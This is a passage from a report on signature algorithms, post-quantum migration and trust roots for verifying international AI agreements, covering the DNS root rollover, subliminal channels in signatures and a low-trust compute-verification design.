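At the time, the IETF's list marked only two algorithms, the RSA version the root already used and ECDSA P-256, as a "must" for both signing and checking. The choice was therefore largely settled before ICANN compared any candidates.

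Replacing hardware also affected the timing of the algorithm change. Under ICANN's *Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024), PTI kept RSA for the key it introduced with its new HSMs, so it did not have to change the hardware and the algorithm at the same time.

ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* sets out eight phases, from the second quarter of 2027 to the third quarter of 2030.

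| Phase | What happens | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| AA | PTI generates an ECDSA key signing key (KSK) | Not needed, since the root zone doesn't change |
| BB | PTI installs the key at its second facility | Not needed |
| CC | PTI prepares the first ECDSA signatures | Stay in this phase |
| DD | ECDSA signatures appear in the root zone, but the public keys do not | Remove the signatures |
| EE | The ECDSA keys appear, and both algorithms sign everything for about two years | Remove the keys but keep the signatures |
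| FF | PTI revokes the RSA key, and 70 days later the RSA keys and signatures disappear | None, though PTI can remove them sooner |
| GG | PTI destroys the RSA key at one facility | None |
| HH | PTI destroys it at the other | None |

In the 2018 and 2026 replacements, PTI published the new public key long before using it. DNSSEC's rules prevent this when the new key also uses a new algorithm, because once the root lists a key for an algorithm, every record in the zone must be signed with that algorithm. ICANN therefore chose double signing, in which each record has both an RSA and an ECDSA signature throughout phase EE.

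Phase DD is needed because resolvers keep copies of records. If the ECDSA keys and signatures appeared on the same day, a resolver could fetch the new list of keys while it still held the previous day's entry for .org, which has only an RSA signature. A strict resolver might reject that entry. Publishing the signatures a quarter before the keys gives the old copies time to expire.

As in 2026, PTI will sign spare sets of key lists so that Verisign can wait or return to the earlier phase. If the operators went back, they would stay in that phase indefinitely while they studied what went wrong and planned a new attempt.

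### The dispute over 1,536 bits

Double signing makes the root's answers larger. Most resolvers accept answers of up to 1,232 bytes in a single packet. If an answer is longer, the server truncates it and the resolver has to retry over TCP, which is slower.

ICANN therefore wants to shorten the RSA zone signing key (ZSK) from 2,048 to 1,536 bits for about three years. An RSA signature is as long as its key, so each signature would shrink from 256 bytes to 192. The draft study gives sizes for large examples of the two most common answers. A referral directs the resolver to a top-level domain's servers and contains one ZSK signature. The figure is for .com, which has the largest referrals for names of a given length. An answer for a nonexistent name contains three signatures. The figure is for a name of about 70 characters, and 99% of queries are that long or shorter. The last column subtracts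 64 bytes for each signature.

| Answer | Share of queries | Today | Double signing | Double signing with the shorter key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | 38.5% | 1,171 bytes | 1,266 bytes | 1,202 bytes |
| Name doesn't exist | 58.1% | 1,087 bytes | 1,370 bytes | 1,178 bytes |

With the shorter key, both answers fit. Verisign submitted measurements of real traffic in which 1–5% of answers would still exceed the limit.

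ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026) shows that this was the most disputed part of the plan. The Security and Stability Advisory Committee estimates that a 1,536-bit key has about 96 bits of strength, compared with 112 for the current key. Each bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so the shorter key would be tens of thousands of times easier to break. Mugure (2026) objected that the packet limit was introduced to prevent packet fragmentation, not to avoid TCP, and that convenience did not justify a weaker key.

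The committee nevertheless supported the shorter, 1,536-bit key as a temporary exception. Verisign replaces the ZSK every quarter, and outsiders can see each public key for only about 110 days. Even an attacker who secretly obtained the public key early and had 193 days could not feasibly break it today. In 2020, researchers set a record by factoring an 829-bit RSA key. The committee asked ICANN to publish an estimate of what an attack on a 1,536-bit key would cost. ICANN accepted the argument about the 110 days but did not promise to publish the estimate.

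Five submitters suggested moving the ZSK to ECDSA first, which would make the shorter RSA key unnecessary. This would break the rule that everything must be signed with every listed algorithm. ICANN acknowledged that well-maintained resolvers would probably handle this, but it didn't want to rely on that for the whole internet.

ICANN's choice seems reasonable for the root, because someone who breaks a ZSK after it is retired cannot use it to forge current answers. The same argument would not justify a 1,536-bit key for an evaluator, because the evaluator's readers will still accept signatures from that key years later.

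The committee also pointed out that ICANN could extend any phase but had not said when it would. ICANN agreed and promised to publish criteria. ICANN was less receptive to the idea of ending phase EE once enough resolvers had the new key. The automatic procedure takes only 30 days, but some operators install root keys by hand or wait for a software release, which can take years. ICANN also distrusted the resolver signal as a trigger, because after the 2018 replacement the signs of reliance on the old key fell and then rose again.

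ICANN received 12 submissions, including the committee's late one. Three organisations supported the plan, and four individuals supported it with recommendations. Another four raised concerns or objections. The committee backed the goal and asked for the changes described above. ICANN made no structural change to the plan, but it promised outreach and software that simulates the phases. It noted a lack of responses from developers and operators of resolvers, on whom the implementation depends.

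### Reports that outlive their algorithm

Neither ICANN's proposal nor its summary of the comments mentions quantum computers. The committee's comment has one sentence on the subject, which says that DNSSEC needs post-quantum signatures less urgently than some other protocols do.

A large enough quantum computer could run Shor's algorithm, which derives the secret key from the public one in both RSA and ECDSA. Because elliptic-curve keys are shorter, ECDSA P-256 would probably fall to a somewhat smaller machine than 2,048-bit RSA. Nobody is known to have built such a machine, but the estimated requirements have fallen. In 2019 researchers estimated that breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google reduced the estimate to under a million.

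The DNS root's signatures expire within weeks, so its operators can wait to replace the signature algorithm until shortly before a quantum computer can break it, provided they can make the change in time. An evaluation report that a regulator may consult in 2046 needs protection much earlier. Suppose an evaluator signs reports with ECDSA in 2026 and destroys the private key in 2029. In 2046, an attacker with such a computer could recover the private key from the public key, which readers have kept, and sign a false report dated 2026. The evaluator could also use this possibility to disown a genuine report that had become embarrassing.

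NIST published two post-quantum signature standards in 2024, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. The security of ML-DSA depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, while that of SLH-DSA depends only on hash functions. Regenscheid (2026), of NIST, gives the sizes for ML-DSA, and ICANN's *DNS Quantum Computing* (2024) gives the other signature sizes.

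| Algorithm | Public key | Signature | Shor's algorithm breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2,048 bits | About 256 bytes | 256 bytes | Yes |
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | Yes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | No known way |
| SLH-DSA, fast version | 32 bytes | 17,088 bytes | No known way |

An ML-DSA signature is almost twice the recommended maximum size of an entire DNS answer. In a 2023 study, ICANN gave size as a primary reason not to use post-quantum algorithms at the root soon, and in 2024 slides it told the DNSSEC community that there was no need to consider them yet. An Internet-Draft at the IETF proposes a compromise that combines a post-quantum KSK with a smaller, conventional ZSK. Only the list of keys would grow, and requests for that list made up about 0.3% of queries in the draft study.

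Signature size matters little to an evaluator, because even the SLH-DSA signature adds less than 2% to a one-megabyte report. It matters more for chips, which sign more often. If each accelerator in the running example signed one reading an hour for 60 days, the 23.04 million signatures would take up 1.5 gigabytes with ECDSA, 56 with ML-DSA-44 and 394 with SLH-DSA. A data centre can store any of these, but the larger ones would take a long time to send to an inspector over a slow link.

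### The American deadlines

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) proposed dates for dropping the older algorithms from NIST's standards. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* still listed that schedule as a draft in August 2026. An executive order in June set an earlier deadline for important federal systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration*. A memo from the White House budget office followed within days, according to FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*. The order exempts national security systems, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Trump sets US agencies a deadline for post-quantum migration*. The National Security Agency (NSA) published a separate schedule for those systems in 2022 and has since updated it.

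| Rule | What it covers | Dates for signatures |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's draft schedule | Algorithms in NIST's standards | 2,048-bit RSA discouraged after 2030, all RSA and ECDSA disallowed after 2035 |
| Executive order | High-value and high-impact civilian federal systems | Post-quantum by 31 December 2031 |
| Budget office memo | Civilian federal agencies | Full migration in 2035 |
| NSA schedule | National security systems | New purchases from January 2027, general use by the end of 2031, with exceptions |

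Dille (2026) reports in *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards* that NIST also published a roadmap in late October for implementing its standards.

If NIST keeps its proposed dates, it will disallow ECDSA five years after the DNS root finishes moving to it. The root isn't a federal system, so ICANN could keep using ECDSA, but HSM makers would have less reason to support it. The current move from RSA will have taken about nine years, from the 2021 security review that recommended planning for it to the destruction of the last RSA key. Another move at that pace would have to begin in 2026 to finish by 2035.

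### Two signatures and a new timestamp

An evaluator might hesitate to rely on an algorithm as new as ML-DSA. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a finalist in NIST's competition for post-quantum signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. According to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?*, SIKE, a candidate for encryption rather than signatures, was broken in 62 minutes the same year.

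A hybrid signature reduces this risk by combining an old and a new algorithm. The evaluator signs the report with both ECDSA and ML-DSA-44, and readers accept it only if both signatures are valid. The two signatures total 2,484 bytes. A forger then needs both a quantum computer and a flaw in ML-DSA. If readers accept either signature, the forger can choose whichever is easier to forge, and the report is less secure than with one good algorithm. German and French government agencies recommend hybrids. The NSA doesn't require them and considers the new algorithms strong enough alone.

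Reports that already have only an ECDSA signature need a fresh timestamp before ECDSA becomes unsafe:

1. In 2026 the evaluator signs the report, and a timestamp service confirms the date. Both use ECDSA.
2. In 2031 an archive collects the report, both signatures, the certificates and the records of revoked keys. A second service timestamps the whole bundle with ML-DSA.
3. In 2046 a regulator checks the ML-DSA timestamp, which shows that everything in the bundle existed in 2031. The old signatures were still hard to forge then, so the regulator can rely on them.

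An attacker who derives the evaluator's ECDSA key in 2046 can't produce a timestamp from 2031. If ML-DSA later weakens, the archive has to add another timestamp before ML-DSA fails, because a timestamp added after an algorithm has failed can't restore trust in its old signatures.

A single timestamp on a transparency log's top hash protects every entry below it, as long as the hash function remains sound. If the function weakens, the log's operator must hash the original reports again with a stronger one. An operator whose log holds only hashes would need help from whoever kept the reports.

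### Algorithms fixed in chips

An organisation can replace its key and software, but some parts of a chip can't be updated. Secure boot relies on a small program in read-only memory, which the chip's maker fixes during manufacture so that attackers can't alter it. If that program can check only ECDSA signatures, anyone who later breaks ECDSA can sign firmware that the chip will accept, and so control what the chip attests.

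One metering design that Ansari reviews would fix the algorithm even more firmly, because each accelerator would have about 10,000 small security blocks, each with its own ECDSA circuit. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Switching to ML-DSA-44 would require redesigning the blocks, because its public keys are 20 times as large as ECDSA's and its signatures are 38 times as large.

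Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering and another 4 years to deploy it widely. If work began at the end of 2026, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. NIST's draft would disallow ECDSA after 2035, when many of these chips would still be in use. Metering chips designed now should therefore use a post-quantum signature algorithm from the start.

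Hash-based signatures suit the permanent part well. Chips often have hash circuits already, an SLH-DSA public key needs only 32 bytes, and a large signature matters little when the chip checks it once at start-up. The NSA recommends two related hash-based methods, LMS and XMSS, for signing firmware. Their signatures are smaller than SLH-DSA's, but the signer must never use a one-time key twice, so restoring an old backup can be dangerous. In April 2026 NIST proposed further versions of SLH-DSA for keys that make only a limited number of signatures. Their signatures would be smaller than those of the existing versions, and the signer would still not need to keep track of one-time keys.

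### How browser makers retired SHA-1

In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues showed that finding two files with the same SHA-1 hash would take far less work than its designers intended. An attacker who can create such collisions could ask a CA to sign a harmless certificate, then copy the signature to a dangerous one with the same hash. Researchers demonstrated this attack in 2008 with MD5, an older hash function. Most websites still used SHA-1 in 2013.

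Microsoft announced that year that Windows would stop accepting SHA-1 web certificates in 2017. The CA/Browser Forum then barred CAs from issuing new ones starting 1 January 2016. In late 2014, Google's Chrome browser began showing weaker security indicators for sites whose SHA-1 certificates would last into 2017, which gave site owners a reason to replace them early. Chrome and Firefox started rejecting the certificates in January 2017. On 23 February, researchers from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash.

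Some users missed the deadline. In February 2016 the payment company Worldpay still had about 10,000 terminals that couldn't handle the newer hash, and Mozilla let the CA Symantec issue it nine more SHA-1 certificates. Another CA, WoSign, issued SHA-1 certificates in 2016 and backdated them to December 2015. Mozilla discovered the backdating, which was one reason browser makers stopped trusting new WoSign certificates.

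The Forum could forbid new certificates, but the deadline was credible mainly because browser makers were going to reject them. Regulators are in a similar position to the browser makers when they decide whether to accept evaluation reports. If they announced that from 2031 they would accept ECDSA signatures only with an independent timestamp from before that year, evaluators would have to switch algorithms and couldn't avoid it by backdating reports.

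### Distrust of the standard-setter

The organisation that writes a standard may have reasons to want it to be weak. In 2006 NIST standardised Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. It used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, and nobody explained where they came from. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that anyone who knew a secret relation between the points could predict the generator's output.

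A version with small numbers shows how. The constants are 8 and 14, and every result is the remainder on division by 103. If the generator's secret state is 4, it outputs 8^4, which gives 79, and its next state is 14^4, which gives 100. Whoever chose the constants knows that 8^5 gives 14, so they can raise the output, 79, to the fifth power and get 100, the next secret state. They can then predict every later output. The real generator hides a few bits of each output, so the attacker has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which is easy for a computer.

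Predictable random numbers can expose a signing key. In the Schnorr example, which used arithmetic modulo 17, the three holders' signature was 16, the random number was 2 and the challenge was 5. Someone who predicts the 2 can solve 16 = 2 + 5 × key (mod 17) to find the key, 13. ECDSA has the same weakness.

In 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST advised against using the generator and later withdrew it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA Security $10 million to make the generator the default in a widely used software library. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. In 2015 the network company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers established that someone had replaced one of the generator's constants. Whoever did so had apparently used a back door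 built for someone else.

This history affected later proposals. In 2013 the NSA published two ciphers for small devices, Simon and Speck, and tried to have the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopt them. Delegates from several countries, including American allies, complained that the agency had not explained its design choices well enough. The responsible ISO committee dropped both ciphers in 2018, although a different committee accepted them for radio tags. Nobody had published a practical attack on the full ciphers, so the delegates were judging the NSA's record and candour as well as the mathematics.

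The NSA also supplied the unexplained starting values used to generate P-256, the curve that the DNS root is about to adopt. Researchers have found no weakness in the curve in more than 25 years. A foreign reader has better grounds to trust ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, because NIST chose them through a public competition in which outside teams designed the algorithms and tried to break one another's.

China and Russia have their own signature standards, SM2 and GOST R 34.10-2012. Both use elliptic curves, so Shor's algorithm would break them too. Both standards have also attracted suspicion. In 2019 the French cryptographer Léo Perrin found an undisclosed structure in a component of Streebog, the hash function that accompanies the Russian standard, though this discovery has not led to an attack. China opened its own call for post-quantum algorithms in 2025.

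The IETF's publications describe how to use both national algorithms in DNSSEC but don't require software to support them. Under ICANN's criteria, neither could be used to sign the root. An evaluator could sign a cross-border report with both SM2 and ML-DSA. A Chinese and an American reader could then each check the signature made with the algorithm they trust, though both would still have to accept the evaluator's key.

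### One algorithm or several

Requiring a single algorithm makes signatures simple to check, because every reader's software supports it. It also prevents an attacker from steering anyone towards a weaker algorithm. But if that algorithm is broken, the signatures on all reports become unreliable. Allowing several algorithms provides alternatives, but it adds code to maintain and gives attackers more ways to get in.

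How readers use the menu makes a large difference. Suppose each of three algorithms has a 2% chance of failing within ten years, independently of the others. (The rate is invented.)

| Readers' rule | Chance that forgery becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Accept one mandatory algorithm | 2% |
| Accept any of three | 5.9% |
| Require two particular algorithms together | 0.04% |

The last figure is too optimistic if the two algorithms depend on similar mathematics. The same quantum computer would break both RSA and ECDSA, so requiring both gives little protection against it. Verisign's *Post Quantum Diversity for DNSSEC* suggests combining at least one conservative algorithm with one that affects DNS traffic less. It describes the conservative fallback as especially important for the root, which publishes its keys long before using them.

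Software can also let an attacker choose the algorithm. In 2015 Tim McLean showed that several programs for checking login tokens read the name of the algorithm from the token. One of the permitted names was "none", so an attacker could remove the signature, write "none" in the token, and the programs would accept it. The reader's software should instead take the algorithm from the evaluator's certificate and reject a report that names a different one.

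An evaluator could use ML-DSA for daily signing, keep an SLH-DSA key in reserve, and give its readers certificates for both in advance. If someone broke ML-DSA, readers would need only an instruction to stop accepting it, which the evaluator would have to sign with the SLH-DSA key. The evaluator should sign a test report with the reserve key every year and ask each regulator to check it, so that any regulator whose software can't read SLH-DSA finds out before an emergency.

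## Who can hold the trust root when states distrust each other?

Even if Chinese and American regulators trust the same signature algorithm, they still need a trust root that both accept. Neither state is likely to accept one that the other controls.

Nuclear arms control raised the same difficulty decades ago. When an inspecting state wants to put an instrument on a host state's territory, the inspector has to know that the host hasn't forged the readings, and the host has to know that the instrument isn't sending out secrets. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the United States saw promises to disarm without adequate control as empty gestures, while the Soviet Union saw attempts to verify military activities before any disarmament as espionage. Instruments in an AI data centre would cause similar friction because they would sit close to model weights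 and customers' data.

### Readable by the host, but not forgeable

Gustavus Simmons worked on this problem at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, for systems that would monitor a ban on nuclear tests. A sealed instrument can resist tampering, but its data must pass through territory that the host country controls.

Suppose the instrument and the inspector share one secret key. The instrument adds an agreed ending to each message, such as 16 zeros after 48 bits of data, and encrypts the whole. If the host alters the encrypted message, the altered version has only about a 1 in 65,536 chance of decrypting to the right ending. But the host can't read the message, so it can't tell whether the instrument is reporting earthquakes or troop movements. If the inspector gives the host the key, the host can read everything, but it can also encrypt a false message with the right ending.

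*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a partial remedy in which the host receives the key for each message as soon as the inspector has the message, and the instrument switches to a new key. The host can then check the message for secrets, but any secrets in it will already have left the country.

A key pair removes the delay, because the instrument signs with a secret key and the host holds the public key from the start. The host can read and check each message before forwarding it, but can't forge one.

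### A message inside the signature

Simmons then noticed that the signature could carry information. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery to 1978, when the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. According to *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (ScienceBlogs, 2018), each silo would have had a sealed unit with a missile sensor and a Soviet-built cryptographic module. The unit would report "missile" or "no missile" and attach a cryptographic checksum. Ten bits are enough to tell 1,000 silos apart, so a module that could secretly send ten bits could reveal a missile's location.

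The Schnorr signature from the threshold example, z = r + c × s, shows how. Suppose the signing key s is 13 and the module is in silo 11 of a small missile field. The module should choose r at random, but it uses its silo number, 11. The public value is 8^11, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 103. If the challenge c is 6, the module computes 11 + 6 × 13 = 89, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 17. It sends 23 and 4 along with the word "missile".

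- The American host compares 8^4 with 23 × 30^6. Both leave 79, so the signature is valid.
- The Soviet inspector, who built the module and knows its signing key, computes 4 − 6 × 13 = −74, which leaves 11 on division by 17.

The host could try every exponent in this example until one gave 23, but the numbers used in practice are too large for that, and nothing distinguishes the 11 from a genuinely random number. Simmons demonstrated the method on a related scheme by Taher Elgamal, in which the hidden message can be as long as the open one. By 1998 the capacity for hidden data had grown from a couple of bits to potentially a couple of hundred.

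An inspector who knows the signing key can also forge readings, so a neutral court would have reason to doubt the readings. But a module can leak a small amount of data without sharing its key. It can generate signatures until the last ten bits of one match the ten bits to be leaked, which takes about 1,000 attempts.

ScienceBlogs reports that the US National Security Agency accepted the idea in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. It also mentions a reader who doubts that Simmons remembered the missile and the treaty correctly, but the mathematics does not depend on those details. The United States never used the scheme, and Simmons said the reason was its cost.

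One remedy is to use an algorithm that permits only one valid signature for each message, such as RSA with fixed padding. The post-quantum algorithms ML-DSA and SLH-DSA permit many, and the host can't tell from outside how the device picked one. So an algorithm that suits an evaluator's long-lived reports may be a poor choice for a sealed device built by a rival.

Simmons's 1988 article, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, addresses forgery by either side. Its scheme links two or more authentication channels in a chain, so that each participant has to trust only the part it contributed. Forging data undetected would require all the participants to collude, and an outside arbiter can be convinced that the data are authentic. Simmons calls this a complete technical solution, but the article assumes a working measuring system and considers only tampering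 with the data. If a host shielded the sensor, readings that missed the monitored activity could still be authenticated.

### How existing regimes divide the work

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty comes closest to Simmons's original problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) notes that it is not on track to enter into force, so states can't yet use its on-site inspections. But most of its 321 planned monitoring stations are working and send data to the treaty organisation in Vienna.

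Host states own and operate the stations. Equipment at each station signs the data but leaves them readable, as Simmons proposed. The signing key stays at the station in a protected device, and the organisation in Vienna certifies the public key. The organisation also signs its commands to the stations so an outsider can't change a sensor's settings. As the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* explains, member states share the seismic and radionuclide data, so they don't have to rely on the organisation's analysis.

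Signing data doesn't prevent a host from withholding it. In August 2019, days after a deadly explosion at a Russian navy test range, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped transmitting. A Russian official said that sharing the data was voluntary.

Other stations can often fill such a gap, because a nuclear test can be detected from abroad. More than 100 stations detected North Korea's test in September 2017, though North Korea hosts none of them. A training run produces no shock wave, so an AI agreement would depend much more on equipment inside the host's own buildings.

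States declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) work inside nuclear facilities to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. The IAEA often shares equipment with a regional inspectorate, such as Euratom in the European Union, but each has to reach its own conclusions. The IAEA's newer cameras sign images inside a sealed housing. Both inspectorates can verify the signatures with the public key, without sharing a secret that would let either one forge an image.

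Sometimes the plant operator already has a suitable instrument, such as a scale. Sandia and European partners developed a prototype called the Enhanced Data Authentication System, which copies the instrument's signal close to the sensor and signs the copy for inspectors, while the operator keeps using the original. The signature lets inspectors detect later changes to the copy, but they still have to test whether the scale is accurate.

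Each state has its own root key for passports, with no common root above it. This key certifies the keys that sign the data on the state's passport chips. States exchange root certificates through diplomatic channels or through a directory run by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. ICAO also publishes a list of national roots, but each border agency decides which ones to accept.

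Under ICAO's rules, a state uses a root key for three to five years and a passport-signing key for up to about three months. The root certificate must stay valid for well over ten years so border guards can check the last passports it covers. A thief who steals a passport-signing key can forge only that country's passports. A state can also sign a passport in a false name, as intelligence services presumably do, and the chip will pass every check. A valid signature doesn't oblige anyone to admit the holder. In December 2022, the EU decided not to accept Russian passports issued in occupied parts of Ukraine.

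### Four arrangements for AI

An AI agreement could copy either model, put one root under joint control, or have no shared root. The host could unplug the equipment in every case, so the table covers only who controls what readers accept as genuine.

| Arrangement | Who can forge | Who can block | What happens when a state leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One international body | The body, or whoever controls its key | The body, or the country where it keeps the key | The body revokes the certificates of that state's devices |
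| Recognised national roots | Each state, about its own data centres | Each reader, by rejecting a root | The others drop one root |
| Root under a joint quorum | Any group that reaches the quorum | Any group large enough to prevent a quorum | The rest replace the key, if enough of them remain |
| No shared root | A side that defeats the other's devices | Either side, but the other notices | The underlying evidence stays with the state that left |

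A single body is the easiest option for people checking attestations, who need only one public key. It would certify the devices that count chips or record workloads in every member state. If its staff certified a device that didn't exist, readings forged in that device's name would look genuine everywhere. The body could publish its key ceremonies, as the DNS root's operators do, but its HSMs would have to be in some country, and that country could seize them, lock the staff out, or leave the agreement.

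If each state holds its own trust root, almost no new institutions are needed, but each state would then vouch for the meters in its own data centres, and it may have the strongest motive to hide what they record. If a state certifies a meter that reads 4,000 chips instead of 16,000, the signature proves only that the state vouched for the false figure. That proof may be useful in a later dispute, but it doesn't let other states verify the number of chips.

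The arrangement works better for evaluators. If two rival states each certify an evaluator under their own root, and both evaluators test the same model, identified by its hash, readers in either state have a report under a root they accept and can compare the two sets of results. The developer would have to admit a foreign evaluator, which may be harder to arrange than the certificates.

With a joint quorum, states would hold shares of the root key and use a threshold signature to certify devices or approve firmware. If signing requires k of n holders, any k of them could together forge a signature, and any n − k + 1 could block one by refusing to sign.

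| Quorum | Holders needed to forge | Holders needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2, two rivals | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 3, two rivals and a neutral state | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |

If two rivals share the key under a 2-of-2 quorum, neither can forge anything alone, but either can stop the system by refusing to sign. A neutral third holder can break a deadlock, but it could also help one rival certify a false device to deceive the other. Larger groups have the same problem if enough holders are allies. With a 3-of-5 quorum, three holders from one military alliance can sign without the other two.

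A state that leaves keeps its share of the root key. In a 3-of-5 arrangement, the other four holders can still sign, but the departed state can also sign if two of them cooperate with it. The remaining holders should therefore use the old root to certify a new one, and at least three of them should then destroy their old shares. In a 2-of-2 arrangement, neither state can sign a successor root after the other leaves, so they should prepare one in advance.

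### Doing without a shared root

Cankaya makes the fullest case for the fourth arrangement in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. The paper is a draft on which Cankaya invites corrections from experts, and the complete system has not been built.

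Cankaya recommends that researchers largely give up on building processors that two rival states could both trust. According to the paper, arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to make such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An attacker at the factory can sabotage a chip without adding any components by changing how the silicon is doped (treated with impurities), and this change would be hard to detect even with an electron microscope.

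Each state would instead rely on devices it has made itself, and the design would compare their outputs:

1. Simple devices called network taps copy all traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside world. They hash the traffic and sign the hashes. Ideally each tap consists of several minimal devices from separate supply chains, which check one another's hashes.
2. The signed hashes leave over an optical fibre that splits towards both states. The host computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the taps have sent nothing else.
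3. The host keeps the original data and writes a list of what each stretch of traffic was, such as the answer to a particular prompt.
4. At any later time, the inspector picks hashes at random. The host has to supply the matching data to a sealed evaluation room in its own data centre. If the data are missing or give a different hash, the host has failed the check.
5. At least three computers in the room repeat the computation and screen it for violations. One is trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. A verdict leaves the room only if they agree.

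The inspector trusts the hashes because of its own tap, and the host trusts that nothing leaks because of its own recomputation. The only parts both sides have to trust are a few that contain no computing logic, such as the splitters, in which two glass fibres touch. Either side can examine these parts under a microscope.

Much of the design is meant to close channels like the one Simmons found. The taps don't send timestamps, because the last digits could carry a message. Instead, each state records when a hash arrives. The host also converts the outgoing light into an electrical signal and back, which removes anything hidden in its colour or timing. The inspector's device receives a copy of the result, so it can detect whether the host changed the hashes.

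But recomputing a hash doesn't check the signature on it. If a tap signs with a randomised algorithm, it can hide data in the signature, as the missile module could. The two states would have to choose an algorithm that allows only one valid signature per hash, or do without individual signatures and rely on the guarded fibre.

Repeating a computation exactly also takes care, because AI chips round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. The host would have to record the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work between chips and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. For speed, the inspector can repeat the computation on an ordinary AI accelerator that it doesn't trust. A small trusted computer gives the accelerator the inputs but not the host's claimed answer, so a sabotaged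 accelerator can't copy that answer.

All of this depends on physical security. Guards, cameras or sensors would have to monitor who enters the data centre, which devices they touch, the cables to the taps and any suspicious radio or acoustic signals. Inspectors would examine a random sample of the other parts. Cankaya treats seals and hardware signing keys as useful extra layers but doesn't rely on them alone.

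The sealed room has a partial precedent in arms control. CIVET, a system for examining nuclear warheads, analyses radiation readings on simple hardware with software that both sides developed. It shows inspectors only a pass or a fail. The sealed room would need far more complicated computers, so the design uses three and compares their results.

If the host leaves the agreement, the inspector keeps a list of hashes that it can no longer check, because the host has all the original data. Old signed readings would remain readable after a departure if a single body or a joint quorum held the trust root. Cankaya's design protects secrets better, but it leaves less usable evidence for a later dispute.

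### What sampling can catch

The design assumes that a cheating state wants to stay in the agreement and therefore has to avoid detection every time. This makes random checks effective against large violations. Suppose a developer secretly uses 4,000 of its 16,000 accelerators for a forbidden training run. If each check samples a random piece of work and detects the run whenever that piece belongs to it, 17 checks have a more than 99% chance of catching the run.

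Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that shows a computation was correct without revealing its data, might one day replace the sealed room, but spot checks that use them could still miss rare violations. Cankaya calculates that if 200,000 GPUs answered about 17 billion requests a day with a fairly small model, 100 more GPUs could produce enough proofs for inspectors to check about 11,000 of those requests. If no check failed that day, inspectors could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules.

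But 0.028% of 17 billion requests is nearly 4.8 million. If a state used an approved model for only 1,000 forbidden requests that day, perhaps for help with a weapon, 11,000 random checks would have a 0.06% chance of finding any of them. Cankaya considers forbidden uses of approved models the hardest violation to detect. Random sampling can deter them only when they are frequent.

### Cost and false alarms

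Cankaya expects acceptance to depend on keeping the cost below 10% of the monitored hardware's, and ideally below 1%. For 16,000 accelerators at the $30,000 each assumed earlier, the limit would be $48 million, and ideally $4.8 million, or $300 per chip. These are targets. Cankaya's cost estimate for the taps assumes that traffic in and out of a data centre is at most about 100 times what customers' requests and answers alone would produce, but the paper lists the actual traffic as an open question.

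Some of the parts are already sold commercially. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 commercial devices to tap and timestamp the traffic on its network in Frankfurt. But Cankaya knows of no commercial tap that hashes traffic at full speed with minimal logic. Training is harder to monitor than answering requests because thousands of chips constantly exchange data, so the taps would have to surround the entire cluster or handle much faster links inside it.

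False alarms could be a bigger obstacle than cost. A hash may fail to match because the host cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or the software has a bug. If inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if they accept every excuse, a cheating host can pass off violations as malfunctions.

Suppose inspectors make 3,000 checks a day and one in 10,000 fails by accident, an error rate invented for illustration. They would have a 26% chance of a false alarm on any given day and about 110 false alarms a year. Repeating each failed check would remove nearly all the random errors, leaving about one false alarm every 90 years. But a software bug or a real violation would produce the same mismatch again. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical errors before deploying it, and to agree on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last,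 that ends by attributing the mismatch to a fault or to malice. The paper doesn't design those steps.

An inspector can also use faults to extract information. If its computer in the sealed room deliberately gives a wrong answer, the three computers disagree and no verdict leaves the room, so the inspector learns one bit. Ten such faults could identify one of 1,000 silos, but would be useless for stealing a model's weights, which take up trillions of bits. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on faults, beyond which the host may investigate.

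### How soon could states verify an agreement?

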